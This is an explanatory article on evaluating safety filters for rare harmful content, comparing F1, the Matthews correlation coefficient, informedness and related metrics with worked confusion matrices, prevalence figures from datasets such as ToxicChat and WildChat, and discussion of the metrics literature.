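# Choosing metrics for classifiers of rare harmful content: Matthews correlation, F1 and the alternatives

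## What do F1 and the Matthews correlation measure, and how rare is harmful content?

A safety filter is a classifier used to block, reroute or remove text. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use filters to catch content that their policies forbid, such as weapons instructions, encouragement of self-harm or hate speech. To test a filter, developers run it on texts whose correct labels they know, count the right and wrong decisions, and combine the counts into a single number, called a metric. Two common metrics are the F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Most text is harmless, often more than 99% of it, so a filter that flags nothing can still get nearly every decision right. The choice of metric therefore matters more than it would if harmful and harmless text were about equally common.

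### Where a filter stands and how it decides

A filter on prompts classifies the user's request before the model writes anything. This takes little compute, but the filter has only the request to go on, and many requests that look harmful would have met with a refusal or a harmless answer anyway. A filter on responses reads the model's answer, usually together with the prompt, so it can assess what the model actually did, but the system may then have to discard a full answer it has already generated. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes both arrangements and tries a compromise, a monitor that reads the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. Filters on prompts and responses are often language models trained or prompted for the job, which are called guard models.

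Developers can filter documents on unwanted subjects out of the training text before they train a model, on the theory that a model can't easily reveal what it wasn't trained on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter built to remove biology that bears on biological weapons. The first stage keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which covers about 92% of the main training set. In the second stage, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier gives each of the other documents a probability of being unsafe, and the filter removes those that score above a fixed threshold.

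In most filters on prompts and responses, a classifier scores each item and the filter flags every item that scores at or above a chosen threshold. The same classifier therefore makes a different filter at each threshold. For example, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, at a threshold of 0.7 because the API's website recommends that value. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used 0.4 after tuning on a separate set of examples. On the same texts, the lower threshold catches at least as many harmful items and raises at least as many false alarms. Each threshold produces one pair of recall and false-positive rate (both defined below), called the filter's operating point.

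### One confusion matrix

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 80 of the harmful items and misses 20, and it also flags 120 harmless ones. Harmful is called the "positive" class because harmful content is what the filter is meant to detect. The counts go into a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
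| Harmful | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 120 false positives (FP) | 9,780 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The basic metrics all come from these four cells.

| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all items | 0.010 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.986 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.400 |
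| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.012 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.533 |
| MCC | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.560 |

Recall is also called sensitivity or the true-positive rate. Many papers report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate (0.988 here). The choice of denominator greatly changes how common false alarms appear, since the 120 here are 1.2% of the harmless items but 60% of everything the filter flags.

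Accuracy, the obvious metric, is a bad one when harmful content is rare. A filter that flags nothing gets 9,900 of the 10,000 items right. Its accuracy of 0.99 is higher than that of the filter in the table, which catches 80 harmful items. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through the same case using both accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the plain average of recall and specificity. The filter that flags nothing has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, since it passes every harmless item but catches no harmful ones, while the filter in the table has a balanced accuracy of 0.894.

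F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that falls closer to the lower of the two. The ordinary average of 0.4 and 0.8 is 0.6, while the harmonic mean is 0.533. In terms of counts, F1 is the number of catches divided by the catches plus the average of the two error counts, here 80 / (80 + 70). A missed harm therefore counts exactly as much as a false alarm. F1 belongs to a family of scores, written Fβ, in which a larger β puts more weight on recall.

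MCC is the Pearson correlation between two columns of ones and zeros. The first column has a 1 for every harmful item, and the second has a 1 for every item the filter flags. The columns average 0.01 and 0.02. If the filter had flagged its 200 items at random, the expected share of items with a 1 in both columns would have been 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or two of the 10,000 items. The actual share is 80 in 10,000, or 0.008. The difference, 0.0078, is the covariance. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the columns, √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995 and √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, gives an MCC of 0.56. An MCC of 1 means that every decision was right, and −1 means that every decision was wrong. Flagging at random gives 0 on average.

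*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) traces F1 to Dice and Sørensen, who each arrived at it in ecology in 1948, and the correlation to Matthews, who proposed it in 1975. It also names two formal differences between the two metrics.

F1 does not use true negatives. If the test set in the example held only 200 harmless items instead of 9,900, with the same 80 catches, 20 misses and 120 false alarms, the filter would be very poor, flagging 60% of harmless text. Its F1 would still be 0.533, but its MCC would be 0.20, because MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix.

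Unlike MCC, F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. If harmless becomes the positive class in the original example, the 9,780 harmless items that got through become true positives and F1 rises to 0.993. MCC stays at 0.56 because its formula treats both classes the same way. Some researchers compute F1 for each class and average the two, which gives 0.763. An F1 score reported without explanation could therefore be 0.53, 0.76 or 0.99 for the same filter, so readers have to check which class is positive.

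The filter that flags nothing has an F1 of 0, because it has no true positives, but its MCC is zero divided by zero. Baygin and colleagues treat MCC as undefined whenever a row or column of the confusion matrix adds up to zero. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros with a tiny number and let it shrink, which gives an MCC of 0. This value is a convention, though it seems sensible for a filter that does nothing.

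The measures above describe a filter at one threshold. Before choosing a threshold, researchers can evaluate the classifier's scores directly. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Average precision, also written AUPRC, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A classifier that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of about 0.5 at any prevalence. Its average precision is roughly equal to the prevalence, so about 0.01 in the example.

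### How rare harmful content is

One harmful item in a hundred is a realistic figure, though measured shares vary widely. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that 0.7% of random tweets were hateful on average, and *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) found that 0.16% of random Nigerian tweets were.

Harmful content was considerably more common in prompts to early public chatbots. Lin and colleagues took a random sample of first messages to the online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, from two weeks in spring 2023. Of 10,166 prompts, 7.10% were toxic, and 1.75% were jailbreaks, attempts to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules. Four researchers labelled the sample, but for much of it they counted prompts with very low Perspective API scores as harmless without reading them. When they tested this shortcut, it missed one of 48 toxic prompts.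 For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT in return for the transcripts, and OpenAI's Moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of users' messages. Nearly nine in ten of those flags were for sexual content. Both services were free and anonymous, which probably attracted people who wanted to test the chatbots' limits.

Rates in commercial products are much lower, at least for narrow categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic looked at about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and found a severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality in roughly 1 in 1,300, or 0.08%. A classifier has to find messages from suicidal users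 too, although they are not harmful content in the way a bomb recipe is. These messages are more than a hundred times rarer than toxic prompts were on the Vicuna demo.

| Items | Share | Who or what labelled them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets from one day in 2022 (HateDay) | 0.7% hateful on average | People | Tonneau and colleagues |
| Random Nigerian tweets (NaijaHate) | 0.16% hateful | People | Tonneau and colleagues |
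| First prompts to the Vicuna demo, 2023 (ToxicChat) | 7.10% toxic | People, after a classifier had set aside low scorers | Lin and colleagues |
| User turns with ChatGPT, 2023–24 (WildChat) | 6.05% flagged | OpenAI's Moderation classifier | Zhao and colleagues |
| ChatGPT messages, 2025 | 0.05% with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | OpenAI's own estimate | OpenAI |
| Web pages in Common Crawl | 4.1% toxic | GPT-4 Omni with a written rubric | Mendu and colleagues |
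| Responses from seven open models, 2026 | 3.66% harmful | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Mishra and colleagues |

Common Crawl is a vast web archive that developers use as a source of training text. Mendu and colleagues also sampled a million pages each from two cleaned-up collections, FineWeb and C4, and found that 3.9% of the FineWeb pages and 2.1% of the C4 pages were harmful.

These rows don't all measure the same thing, because their labels and units differ. "Hateful" is a narrower label than "toxic", and the share of people affected can be higher than the share of messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is three times its figure for messages, even though the message figure also includes implicit signs.

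A bigger mistake is to treat the share of items a classifier flags as the prevalence. The filter in the worked example flags 2% of items, but only 1% of items are harmful. Zhao and colleagues ran a second classifier, the open-source Detoxify, over the same user turns. It flagged 8.12%, and both classifiers flagged only 3.73%. When the team checked turns that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. Each classifier was evidently missing a lot, so the true share may well be higher than either classifier's figure.

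For rarer content, the flag rate tends instead to overstate how much is harmful. If 500 messages in a million (0.05%) are harmful, a classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will flag 400 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless messages. Its flag rate is 0.14%, nearly three times the true rate. OpenAI makes the same point about its own estimates by noting that even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

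Removal figures from social media platforms need similar care. Meta removed less than 1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). That figure includes posts removed by mistake and excludes harmful posts that stayed up. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports an "enforcement precision" of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision figures from real operations are useful, but they aren't enough to calculate recall, F1 or MCC, because precision doesn't account for false negatives.

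The tweets, prompts and web pages in the table are natural samples, drawn at random from real text, so their share of harmful items is about the same as in the text a filter would process. Collecting harmful text this way is slow, since 30,000 random Nigerian tweets contain only about 48 hateful ones. Researchers therefore often build enriched collections, which deliberately include a larger share of harmful items. In NaijaHate, 33% of the tweets chosen by keyword were hateful.

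The 2026 responses also come from an enriched collection, despite their low rate of harm. Mishra and colleagues gave seven models a pool of prompts, 53% of which were labeled malicious. Only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, because the models usually answered safely. The share would presumably be even lower with an ordinary mix of prompts.

Developers can also choose test items for their difficulty. For the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. A similar caution applies to OpenAI's older public test set for moderation classifiers, on which Mendu and colleagues compared several filters. It holds 522 toxic texts and 1,158 harmless ones, so 31% are toxic. A filter that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 69% on that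 set and 99.8% on the random Nigerian tweets.

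## Why is the Matthews correlation recommended over F1, and does the argument hold when harmful items are the minority?

Chicco and Jurman recommend that researchers in every field judge binary classifiers by MCC rather than F1 or accuracy. They argue, correctly, that MCC is high only when a classifier gets most of the positive items and most of the negative items right, in proportion to the size of each class, while F1 can be high for a classifier that gets every negative item wrong. But their main example has ten times as many positive items as negative ones, and a safety filter usually handles far more harmless items than harmful ones. When harmful items are the minority and count as the positive class, F1 is also low for a classifier that gets every negative item wrong.

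### The main example, with the labels swapped

Chicco and Jurman imagine a medical classifier applied to 100 people, of whom 91 are sick (the positive class) and 9 are healthy. It correctly identifies 90 of the sick people but calls all 9 healthy people sick. Its precision is 0.91 and its recall 0.99, so its F1 is 0.95. The numerator of MCC is 90 × 0 − 9 × 1 = −9, and the denominator is √(99 × 91 × 9 × 1) ≈ 285, which gives an MCC of −0.03, about what random guessing would get.

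MCC is the better measure here because the classifier doesn't distinguish healthy people from sick ones. Labelling everyone sick would give a slightly higher F1 (0.953, against the classifier's 0.947).

Swapping the labels makes the nine people the positive class. The example then describes a filter that receives 9 harmful items and 91 harmless ones, and flags only one item, which is harmless. It has no true positives, 9 false negatives, 1 false positive and 90 true negatives. MCC is still −0.03, but F1 falls from 0.95 to 0, which makes the filter's failure obvious. Accuracy is misleading here, because it is 0.90 even though the filter catches no harmful items.

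Chicco and Jurman work through six cases. The table adds the F1 a classifier would get on the same data by flagging everything.

| Case | Positives in 100 | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | F1 from flagging everything | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 91 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| A2 | 75 | 5 | 70 | 6 | 19 | 0.12 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
| B1 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
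| B2 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 46 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| C1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.19 |
| C2 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 88 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

F1 makes a bad classifier look good in A1 and B1, where positives are 91% and 50% of the data. In C1 and C2, where positives are scarce, F1 and MCC are both low, and Chicco and Jurman list both metrics as informative. Their conclusion still warns against F1 on imbalanced data in general. In a later paper, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) write more narrowly that F1 can give inflated results "especially on positively-imbalanced datasets".

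Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) make a more general version of the argument in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, using four rates: recall, specificity, precision, and negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged items that really are negative. MCC can't exceed the square root of the product of these rates, so none of them can be lower than MCC squared. An MCC of 0.9 therefore guarantees that all four are at least 0.81. By their count, a high F1 guarantees only that precision and recall are high.

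A classifier can have high precision and low specificity only when positives are common, as they are in A1. The paper explains the gap by saying this can happen when positives are rare, which is backwards. If 1% of items are harmful and a filter flags half of the harmless ones, its precision can't exceed 2%.

When harmful content is rare, a high F1 does guarantee that all four rates are high. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful, a filter with an F1 of at least 0.9 can raise at most 22 false alarms and miss at most 18 harmful items. Its specificity is therefore above 99.7% and its negative predictive value above 99.8%.

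### What guessing scores on each metric

Part of the case for MCC still holds when harmful items are the minority. Random guessing gets an average MCC of 0 at any prevalence, while an F1 score means little unless the reader knows how common the positive class was.

Suppose a filter flags a share q of all items at random and the prevalence is p. On average its recall is q and its precision is p, so its F1 is about 2pq/(p + q). This grows with q, so the best guessing strategy is to flag everything, which gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). *Comparing φ and the F-measure as performance metrics for software-related classifications* (Lavazza and Morasca, 2022) uses a different baseline, a guesser that flags items at the same rate as the prevalence and has an expected F1 of p.

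| Prevalence | F1, flagging at the prevalence rate | F1, tossing a coin | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At a prevalence of 1%, no way of guessing gets an average F1 above 0.02. The filter in the earlier example has an F1 of 0.53, which is much better.

But developers often test filters on collections enriched with harmful items, and the concern about F1 applies there. In the pool of prompts that Mishra and colleagues gave to seven models, 53% were labelled malicious, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.69. On OpenAI's older moderation test set, where 31% of the texts are toxic, it would get 0.47. An F1 of 0.65 would be respectable on a random sample of ordinary traffic, but on the 53% pool it's worse than flagging everything. A reader with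 only the F1 score couldn't tell which was the case, so Lavazza and Morasca want researchers to report the share of positives alongside it.

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, measured these baselines by simulating 100 runs of random predictions at each of many class ratios, from 99 positives per negative to 99 negatives per positive. Average F1 was about 0.5 with equal classes, rose to about 0.70 when positives dominated, and was below 0.1 when 5% of items were positive, roughly as the coin-toss column predicts. The means of average precision and AUROC were also about what random scores should get, but AUROC varied so much between runs that a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance. F1 and MCC were usually within 0.05 of their averages.

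Hermary and colleagues rescale MCC to run from 0 to 1 by adding one and halving, so guessing scores 0.5 instead of 0. Chicco and Jurman do the same in some of their charts. The filter in the earlier example has an F1 of 0.53 and an ordinary MCC of 0.56, but its rescaled MCC is 0.78, which looks much better than its F1. Rescaling particularly inflates the score of a filter that does almost nothing. For classifiers that catch under 10% of the positives and let through more than 90% of the negatives, Hermary and colleagues found that the rescaled MCC averaged about 0.5 at every class ratio, while F1 stayed very low. They describe F1 as well suited to data in which the positive class is the minority.

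### Do the two metrics pick different classifiers?

Someone choosing between two filters may only need the better one to score higher. Chicco and Jurman tested this on real gene activity data from the colon tissue of 62 people, 40 with cancer and 22 healthy. They trained five classifiers, repeated the experiment ten times with different random splits, and averaged the results. The last column of the table below isn't in their paper. It was calculated by applying their average error rates to all 62 people, with healthy as the positive class.

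| Classifier | MCC | F1, cancer as positive | Recall | Specificity | F1, healthy as positive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Decision tree | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Radial support vector machine | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

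Gradient boosting comes first by MCC but fourth by F1, and k-nearest neighbours comes first by F1 but third by MCC. Chicco and Jurman side with MCC, because k-nearest neighbours wrongly calls about half of the healthy people sick. They also point out that the radial support vector machine has an F1 of 0.75 although it recognises only 40% of the healthy people. (Declaring everyone sick would have scored 0.78.)

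Positives are again the majority here, at 65%. When the smaller class is the positive one, F1 ranks the five classifiers in the same order as MCC. This F1 ranking is a rough reconstruction, because averages over ten splits don't convert exactly, but the gaps are fairly wide. The experiment is also weak evidence about rankings in general. Each test set held about 12 people and the paper omits standard deviations, so some of the differences between classifiers could easily be noise.

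Far more data comes from software engineering, where researchers train classifiers to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, collected eight studies that reported both F1 and MCC, and compared every pair of classifiers that a study had run on the same data. In 927 of 4,017 comparisons (23%), one classifier had the higher F1 and the other had the higher MCC. They extended the search to 38 studies in Yao and Shepperd (2021), *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research*, and found nearly the same rate of disagreement, 2,737 of 12,471 comparisons (22%).

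The 112 data sets in the 2020 paper ranged from 0.4% to 95.6% defective, with a median of about 13.5%, and the link between imbalance and disagreement was weak. The researchers had expected the most imbalanced data to cause the most reversals, but if anything, reversals were more common when the share of defective items was closer to 50%.

Reversals were more common when the two classifiers had similar F1 scores. In the 2021 paper, the metrics gave opposite rankings in 33% of the comparisons with the smallest differences in F1 (below about 0.03) and in 11% of those with the largest. Yao and Shepperd calculated odds of 0.5 that a small difference in F1 points the wrong way, which means one chance in three, but they misread this as an even chance.

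They also call the reversed results erroneous, which assumes that MCC is right whenever it disagrees with F1. The counts show that the choice of metric often decides which of two similar classifiers wins, including on data where positives are a minority, but they can't show that MCC is right in those cases.

Some of the examples behind the criticism are less relevant to filters because most of the items in them are positive. The 2020 paper found a cluster of classifiers with near-perfect F1 and an MCC around zero, all tested on one data set in which more than 95% of the items were defective. The 2021 paper's most extreme example is a hypothetical confusion matrix in which 39 of the 40 items are positive and the classifier has an F1 of 0.93 despite performing worse than chance.

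Lavazza and Morasca proved that F1 and MCC tend to rank two classifiers the same way when positives are rare, because MCC then comes close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean. They advise using F1 only in that case. They also answer the complaint that F1 ignores true negatives. A given test set has a fixed number of harmless items, so each extra false alarm means one fewer true negative, and false alarms lower F1. The complaint therefore matters mainly when comparing scores from different test sets.

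Hermary and colleagues found that their four metrics agreed less with one another when anomalies made up under 6% of the data than when they made up between 10% and 28%. This result doesn't quite fit the proof. However, the researchers gave equal weight to every combination of recall and specificity, including those of classifiers that nobody would deploy because they flag most of the harmless items.

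F1 and MCC can still rank usable filters differently. The filter in the earlier example catches 80 of 100 harmful items with 120 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.533 and an MCC of 0.560. A stricter filter might catch 54 with 46 false alarms, which gives a slightly higher F1 of 0.540 but a lower MCC of 0.535. Neither metric gives a failed filter a good score here. The first filter finds 26 more harmful items but raises 74 more false alarms, and whether that's a good trade depends on how serious a missed item is compared with a false alarm.

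### Powers's criticism and the case for informedness

In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) rejects F1 more firmly than Chicco and Jurman do, but he doesn't conclude that MCC should normally replace it. He lists seven flaws and considers the most serious to be that F1 rewards a system for favouring the majority class. His example is software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb about 10%. A program that always answers "noun" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90% on nouns, which gives it an F1 of 0.95 even though it ignores the rest of the sentence. Powers reports that developers raised their F-scores by making systems guess in this way.

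As in case A1, the positive class is the large majority. If "verb" were the positive class, the same program would have an F1 of 0. Powers largely concedes this when he writes that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class. He adds that some other measure is always better, though the difference can be small.

Several of his other objections apply whatever the prevalence. F1 ignores true negatives, and he doesn't fully accept the reply that a fixed test set makes up for the omission, since true negatives can't be recovered from F1 when there are no true positives. He also argues that F1 scores can't sensibly be averaged over classes, runs or data sets. Recall is a share of the truly positive items and precision is a share of the flagged items, but F1 divides by the average of those two counts, which doesn't correspond to any actual group of items. He says much the same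 about averaging MCC, though, so this objection isn't a reason to switch from F1 to MCC.

Powers prefers informedness, also known as Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. It ranges from −1 to 1, and any form of guessing scores 0 on average because a guesser flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate. The filter in the earlier example has an informedness of 0.800 − 0.012 = 0.788. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on a different scale, equal to (informedness + 1) / 2.

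In *Evaluation* (2020, first published in 2011), Powers interprets informedness as the probability that a decision is based on information rather than chance. Chicco and colleagues illustrate this with three students who take a yes/no exam, copying 25%, 50% and 75% of the correct answers respectively and guessing the rest. Their informedness is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the students guess "yes". MCC can differ from these values when the share of "yes" among the correct answers differs from the share among the guesses. Chicco and colleagues defend MCC but concede that only informedness and balanced accuracy measure how far a classifier is from guessing.

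MCC combines informedness with markedness, which is precision plus negative predictive value minus one. In the earlier example, informedness is 0.788 and markedness is 0.400 + 0.998 − 1 = 0.398. Their geometric mean is 0.560, which is the filter's MCC. Powers recommends informedness when one of the two sets of labels being compared is trusted, and MCC when neither has priority, as when two people label the same texts.

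Informedness leaves out markedness, which is a serious drawback when harmful content is rare. Chicco and colleagues give the example of a test applied to 100,001 people, of whom 101 are sick. The test correctly flags 100 of the sick people and wrongly flags 5,000 healthy ones. Its informedness is 0.94, which looks excellent, but only 2% of the people flagged are sick. MCC is 0.14 and F1 is 0.04. The test is still far better than guessing, because a positive result makes illness about 19 times as likely as before, and Chicco and colleagues suggest that it could help select people for further tests. A classifier with the same results would likewise be a reasonable first stage for a content filter, but if the filter blocked everything the classifier flagged, 98% of the blocked items would be harmless.

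This is hard to see in informedness because it gives each class the same total weight regardless of size. With 100 harmful items and 9,900 harmless ones, one more missed harmful item lowers informedness by 0.01, and so do 99 more false alarms. One more miss lowers F1 more than one more false alarm does, because it also removes a true positive. For the filter in the earlier example, another miss would lower F1 from 0.533 to 0.528, while another false alarm would lower it only to 0.532. In MCC, the relative weight of the two errors is harder to see and changes with the number of items flagged. None of these weightings is based on the actual consequences of the errors.

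### When MCC is undefined

MCC is zero divided by zero when a filter flags nothing, when it flags everything, and when the test set contains only one class. Chicco, Starovoitov and Jurman (2021), in *The Benefits of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC)*, propose a value for every such case. If only one cell of the confusion matrix is nonzero, they set MCC to 1 when those decisions are correct and −1 when they are wrong. In the other undefined cases they set it to 0. Powers also arrives at zero when there is nothing to predict or the classifier makes no effective prediction.

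These values work badly for test sets with a single class. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 100 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. A filter that catches 50 of them gets an MCC of 0, and so does one that catches 99, but one that catches all 100 gets 1. F1 works better on this test because precision is always 1, so F1 rises with recall, from 0.67 at 50 catches to 0.995 at 99.

F1 is also no use on a set of only harmless prompts, because it is 0 whether the classifier raises one false alarm or a thousand. With no false alarms, it is zero divided by zero, which Chicco and Jurman set to 1.

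One-class test sets can also arise by accident. If 1% of items are harmful, about 37% of random samples of 100 items will contain no harmful items. Yao and Shepperd suspect that some of the 235 F1 scores of exactly zero in their collection arose in a similar way, because splitting a small data set for testing can leave a part with no positives. A test on harmful items alone can measure recall, and a test on harmless items alone can measure the false-positive rate. Since both are well defined, it makes more sense to report them than to fill in a conventional value for MCC or F1.

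## What happens to each score as harmful items become rarer?

If harmful items become rarer but are otherwise the same, a filter's recall and false-positive rate don't change, because each is calculated from only one class. Precision, F1 and MCC depend on both classes, so they change, and they fall a long way when harmful content is rare. A filter can have an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced test set and 0.02 on real traffic, even with the same recall and false-positive rate on both.

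### One filter at five prevalences

Let R be the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the prevalence. The filter correctly flags a share Rp of all items and wrongly flags a share f(1 − p), so the total share it flags is q = Rp + f(1 − p). These quantities determine the three scores.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Precision | Rp / q |
| F1 | 2Rp / (q + p) |
| MCC | (R − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))] |

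MCC is the covariance, Rp − pq = p(1 − p)(R − f), divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Chicco and colleagues use this formula to show that MCC equals informedness, R − f, times a factor that depends on the prevalence and on how often the filter flags items.

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Prevalence | Caught per million items | False alarms per million items | Precision | F1 | MCC |
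|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The scores barely change as prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. At 1%, false alarms outnumber the harmful items caught, and at 0.01% there are 111 false alarms for every harmful item caught. That prevalence is realistic for some purposes, since OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

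The ratio of catches to false alarms is (R/f) × p/(1 − p). R/f is the positive likelihood ratio, which is 90 for this filter. Precision therefore drops below one half when prevalence drops below roughly f/R, or 1.1% here. To keep a precision of 0.48 at a prevalence of 0.1%, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, and at 0.01% it would need about 1 in 10,000.

The drop in both scores depends on how the prevalence compares with the false-positive rate. Baygin and colleagues did the same calculation for a weaker filter, with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 10%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its F1 is 0.016 and its MCC is 0.074, close to the better filter's scores at 0.01%. The weaker filter has ten times the false-positive rate, so its scores fall this low at about ten times the prevalence.

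Average precision falls too, although it doesn't depend on a threshold. In another example, Baygin and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeated each negative score 99 times, which cut positives from 50% of the data to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

F1 falls steadily as harmful items become rarer, but MCC can rise before it falls. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) plots MCC against prevalence for classifiers that predict the properties of chemicals, and describes the curve as umbrella-shaped. An imperfect classifier's MCC is normally zero at both ends, where one class disappears, and highest somewhere in between. The filter in the table reaches its highest MCC, 0.91, when about a quarter of items are harmful, which is why its MCC is nearly the same at 50% and 10% prevalence.

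### Why F1 falls faster than MCC

Once the prevalence is far below the false-positive rate, almost everything the filter flags is a false alarm, and q is close to f. The formulas then simplify to

F1 ≈ 2Rp / f

MCC ≈ R × √(p / f)

F1 is approximately proportional to the prevalence, and MCC to its square root. If harmful items become a hundred times rarer, F1 falls to about a hundredth, but MCC only falls to about a tenth. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the approximations give an F1 of 0.018 and an MCC of 0.090 for the filter above, very close to the exact values.

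At a prevalence of 0.1%, a filter that catches 90% of harmful items and raises 11 false alarms per catch has an F1 of 0.15 and an MCC of 0.27. Someone used to reading F1 scores might find 0.27 more encouraging, but the two scores are on different scales, so MCC's slower fall doesn't make it a more favourable assessment of the filter.

MCC depends on prevalence, and for the filter in the table it falls by a factor of ten as harmful items become rarer. Its reputation for coping with imbalance can therefore mislead. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls MCC robust and lists precision, negative predictive value, accuracy and F1 as measures that depend on prevalence, but not MCC.

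### MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall

Lavazza and Morasca's point that MCC comes close to this geometric mean when positives are rare takes only a few steps to derive. Crall (2026), in *The MCC Approaches the Geometric Mean of Precision and Recall*, keeps the true positives, false positives and false negatives fixed and lets the number of true negatives grow without limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the MCC formula by TN gives

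MCC = (TP − FP × FN / TN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(1 + FP/TN)(1 + FN/TN)]

As TN grows, every term divided by it goes to zero, which leaves

TP / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)] = √(precision × recall)

This geometric mean is also called the Fowlkes–Mallows index. For rare content, choosing between MCC and F1 is therefore close to choosing between two ways of averaging precision and recall.

The approximation is good for the filter in the table. The geometric mean is 0.655 and the exact MCC is 0.650 at a prevalence of 1%, compared with 0.273 and 0.271 at 0.1%, and 0.090 and 0.089 at 0.01%. The approximation is somewhat worse when the false-positive rate is high. For the weaker filter of Baygin and colleagues, the geometric mean is 0.080 and the MCC is 0.074 at a prevalence of 0.1%.

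The averages also explain why F1 falls faster than MCC. Recall stays at 0.9 while precision approaches zero. The harmonic mean of two very unequal numbers is about twice the smaller one, so F1 falls to about twice the precision. A geometric mean gives the larger number more influence than a harmonic mean does, so high recall slows the fall in MCC.

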